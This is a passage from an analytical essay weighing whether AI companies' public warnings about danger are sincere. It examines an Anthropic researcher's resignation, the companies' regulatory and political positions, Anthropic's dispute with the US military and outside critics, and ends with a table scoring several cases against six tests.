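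OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even when doing so costs it money. The employees agree with what the companies say in public about the danger, but are more pessimistic about what the companies will do. Their accounts are evidence against the idea that a press office invented the alarm. However, the Axios report can't show what share of the staff agrees with them, because the sources were anonymous and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than their colleagues do.

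### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wanted a pause in development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's fears and stayed at the company.

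Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. An employee who only wanted attention could have waited until November and taken the money, so the resignation is strong evidence that Coxon believes what he says. It is not quite conclusive, because his post, which had more than 115 million views by the next day, could still bring him book deals or a new career.

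It is much weaker evidence about the danger. Suppose a company employs 3,000 people and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming alarmed enough to resign even if the danger is small. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

If the danger were obvious enough to insiders that each had a 1 in 100 chance of resigning, about 30 out of 3,000 would leave. Outsiders would therefore learn more from counting resignations than from studying a single one, however sincere.

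Coxon made the sacrifice, so it does not count in Anthropic's favor when judging the company by what it has given up. He complained that the companies believed in the danger and raced anyway. That weakens the argument that the warnings are invented, but it supports the criticism that Anthropic does too little about them. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI still used the occasion to promote their own safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders.

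### The rules each company asked for

In 2025 the two companies took different positions on AI regulation. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, and in September it endorsed SB 53, a California bill that became law the same month. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

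That threshold covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but almost no start-ups, so SB 53 does not fit the charge that Anthropic wants rules to keep small rivals out. But Anthropic already published the kind of safety policy the law requires. It could therefore support SB 53 with little extra work, while the law obliged less careful rivals to do what Anthropic was already doing.

Two years after its chief executive signed the statement on extinction, OpenAI asked for lighter rules. In a March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, it proposed that federal law override state AI laws and that developers and the government form a voluntary partnership. In August it urged California's governor to treat developers that had accepted federal or European safety commitments as complying with the state's rules. A worried developer may reasonably object to fifty sets of state rules, but voluntary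 commitments don't bind developers that refuse to make them.

By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for binding national rules. It may have changed its mind because of the summer's incidents, or it may have seen that regulation was coming and preferred one federal law to many stricter state ones. Its positions on the details of particular bills, such as fines and inspectors' right to publish, would help show which explanation is right. Amodei's July proposal went further than either company's 2025 positions because it would let a federal agency block releases, including Anthropic's.

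Political spending also complicates the comparison. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, but legislators who hear Altman ask for regulation will notice what OpenAI's president funds.

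### The case for the developers and the case against

The developers' warnings are older than their products. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before co-founding Anthropic. These statements make it unlikely that either man invented the danger for a share sale, but they don't rule out commercial influence on the timing and wording of the 2026 warnings.

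Commercial cost is stronger evidence for the defence, and the best example is Anthropic's dispute with the US military. Anthropic refused to give the military permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute might make customers delay or cancel purchases.

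Few companies that weren't worried about AI's risks would have chosen that fight, although it may also have won Anthropic some customers and recruits. The dispute also bears on Shoker's complaint, because Anthropic lost government business over surveillance and AI in war, two of the subjects she thinks talk of extinction pushes aside. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company would stop building a model it believed could end humanity.

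David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, considers the calls for a slowdown fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The parts of that accusation that outsiders can check do not hold up well. SB 53 exempts small companies, and evidence from Epoch AI and Anthropic's own test logs supports part of what the company said about its models' hacking. His accusation is stronger when applied to forecasts of catastrophe, which nobody can check. Sacks also has an interest of his own, since venture capitalists invest in companies that regulation might slow down.

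The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, organised a new statement on 18 November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster.

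Sacks thinks that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, while many of the safety researchers who signed think that it describes the danger correctly but does too little about it. Evidence that Anthropic believes its own warnings weakens Sacks's case and strengthens the researchers', because a company that believes such warnings has less excuse for racing. The researchers' factual claims are also easier to confirm, because the 2023 promise is no longer in place and the prospectus describes self-improvement as central to the business. Whether racing is wrong depends on whether having a careful company in the lead makes everyone safer, as Anthropic maintains, or only makes its rivals hurry.

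The table applies the six tests to the main cases. "Missing" marks a question that the evidence described above does not settle.

| Test | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, 2026 | OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the speaker | Low; nothing to sell yet | Some sales delayed. Missing: whether Anthropic had the computers to serve more customers | Dropping it avoided a cost | Two-week pause, one abandoned run and extra monitoring. Missing: total cost | Low; omission would have been riskier |
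| Outside verification | Partial; others copied the model and surveyed readers | Partial; Epoch AI confirmed better exploitation of flaws but not better detection | Anyone can compare the two policies | Partial; reviewers found flaws. Missing: verification of the fixes | Incidents partly checkable; forecasts not |
| Specificity | High | High | Fairly high in 2023; lower afterwards | High about break-ins | High about incidents; low about extinction |
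| Consistency between audiences | Missing | Missing: what Anthropic told prospective customers | Poor over time; conditional offer since June | Missing: what OpenAI told investors | Mixed; milder than Amodei's public estimates, and openly committed to self-improvement |
| Action when it is expensive | Weak test; little at stake | Partial; general release of a similar model after two months | Failed, unless a lone pause would have been useless | Mostly passed, though September's pause was brief | Missing: what Anthropic will do if rivals don't slow down |
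| Whom the proposed rules would bind | No rule proposed | No rule proposed | Bound only Anthropic; now depends on rivals | Lighter rules sought in 2025, binding national ones in 2026. Missing: positions on details of bills | No rule proposed |
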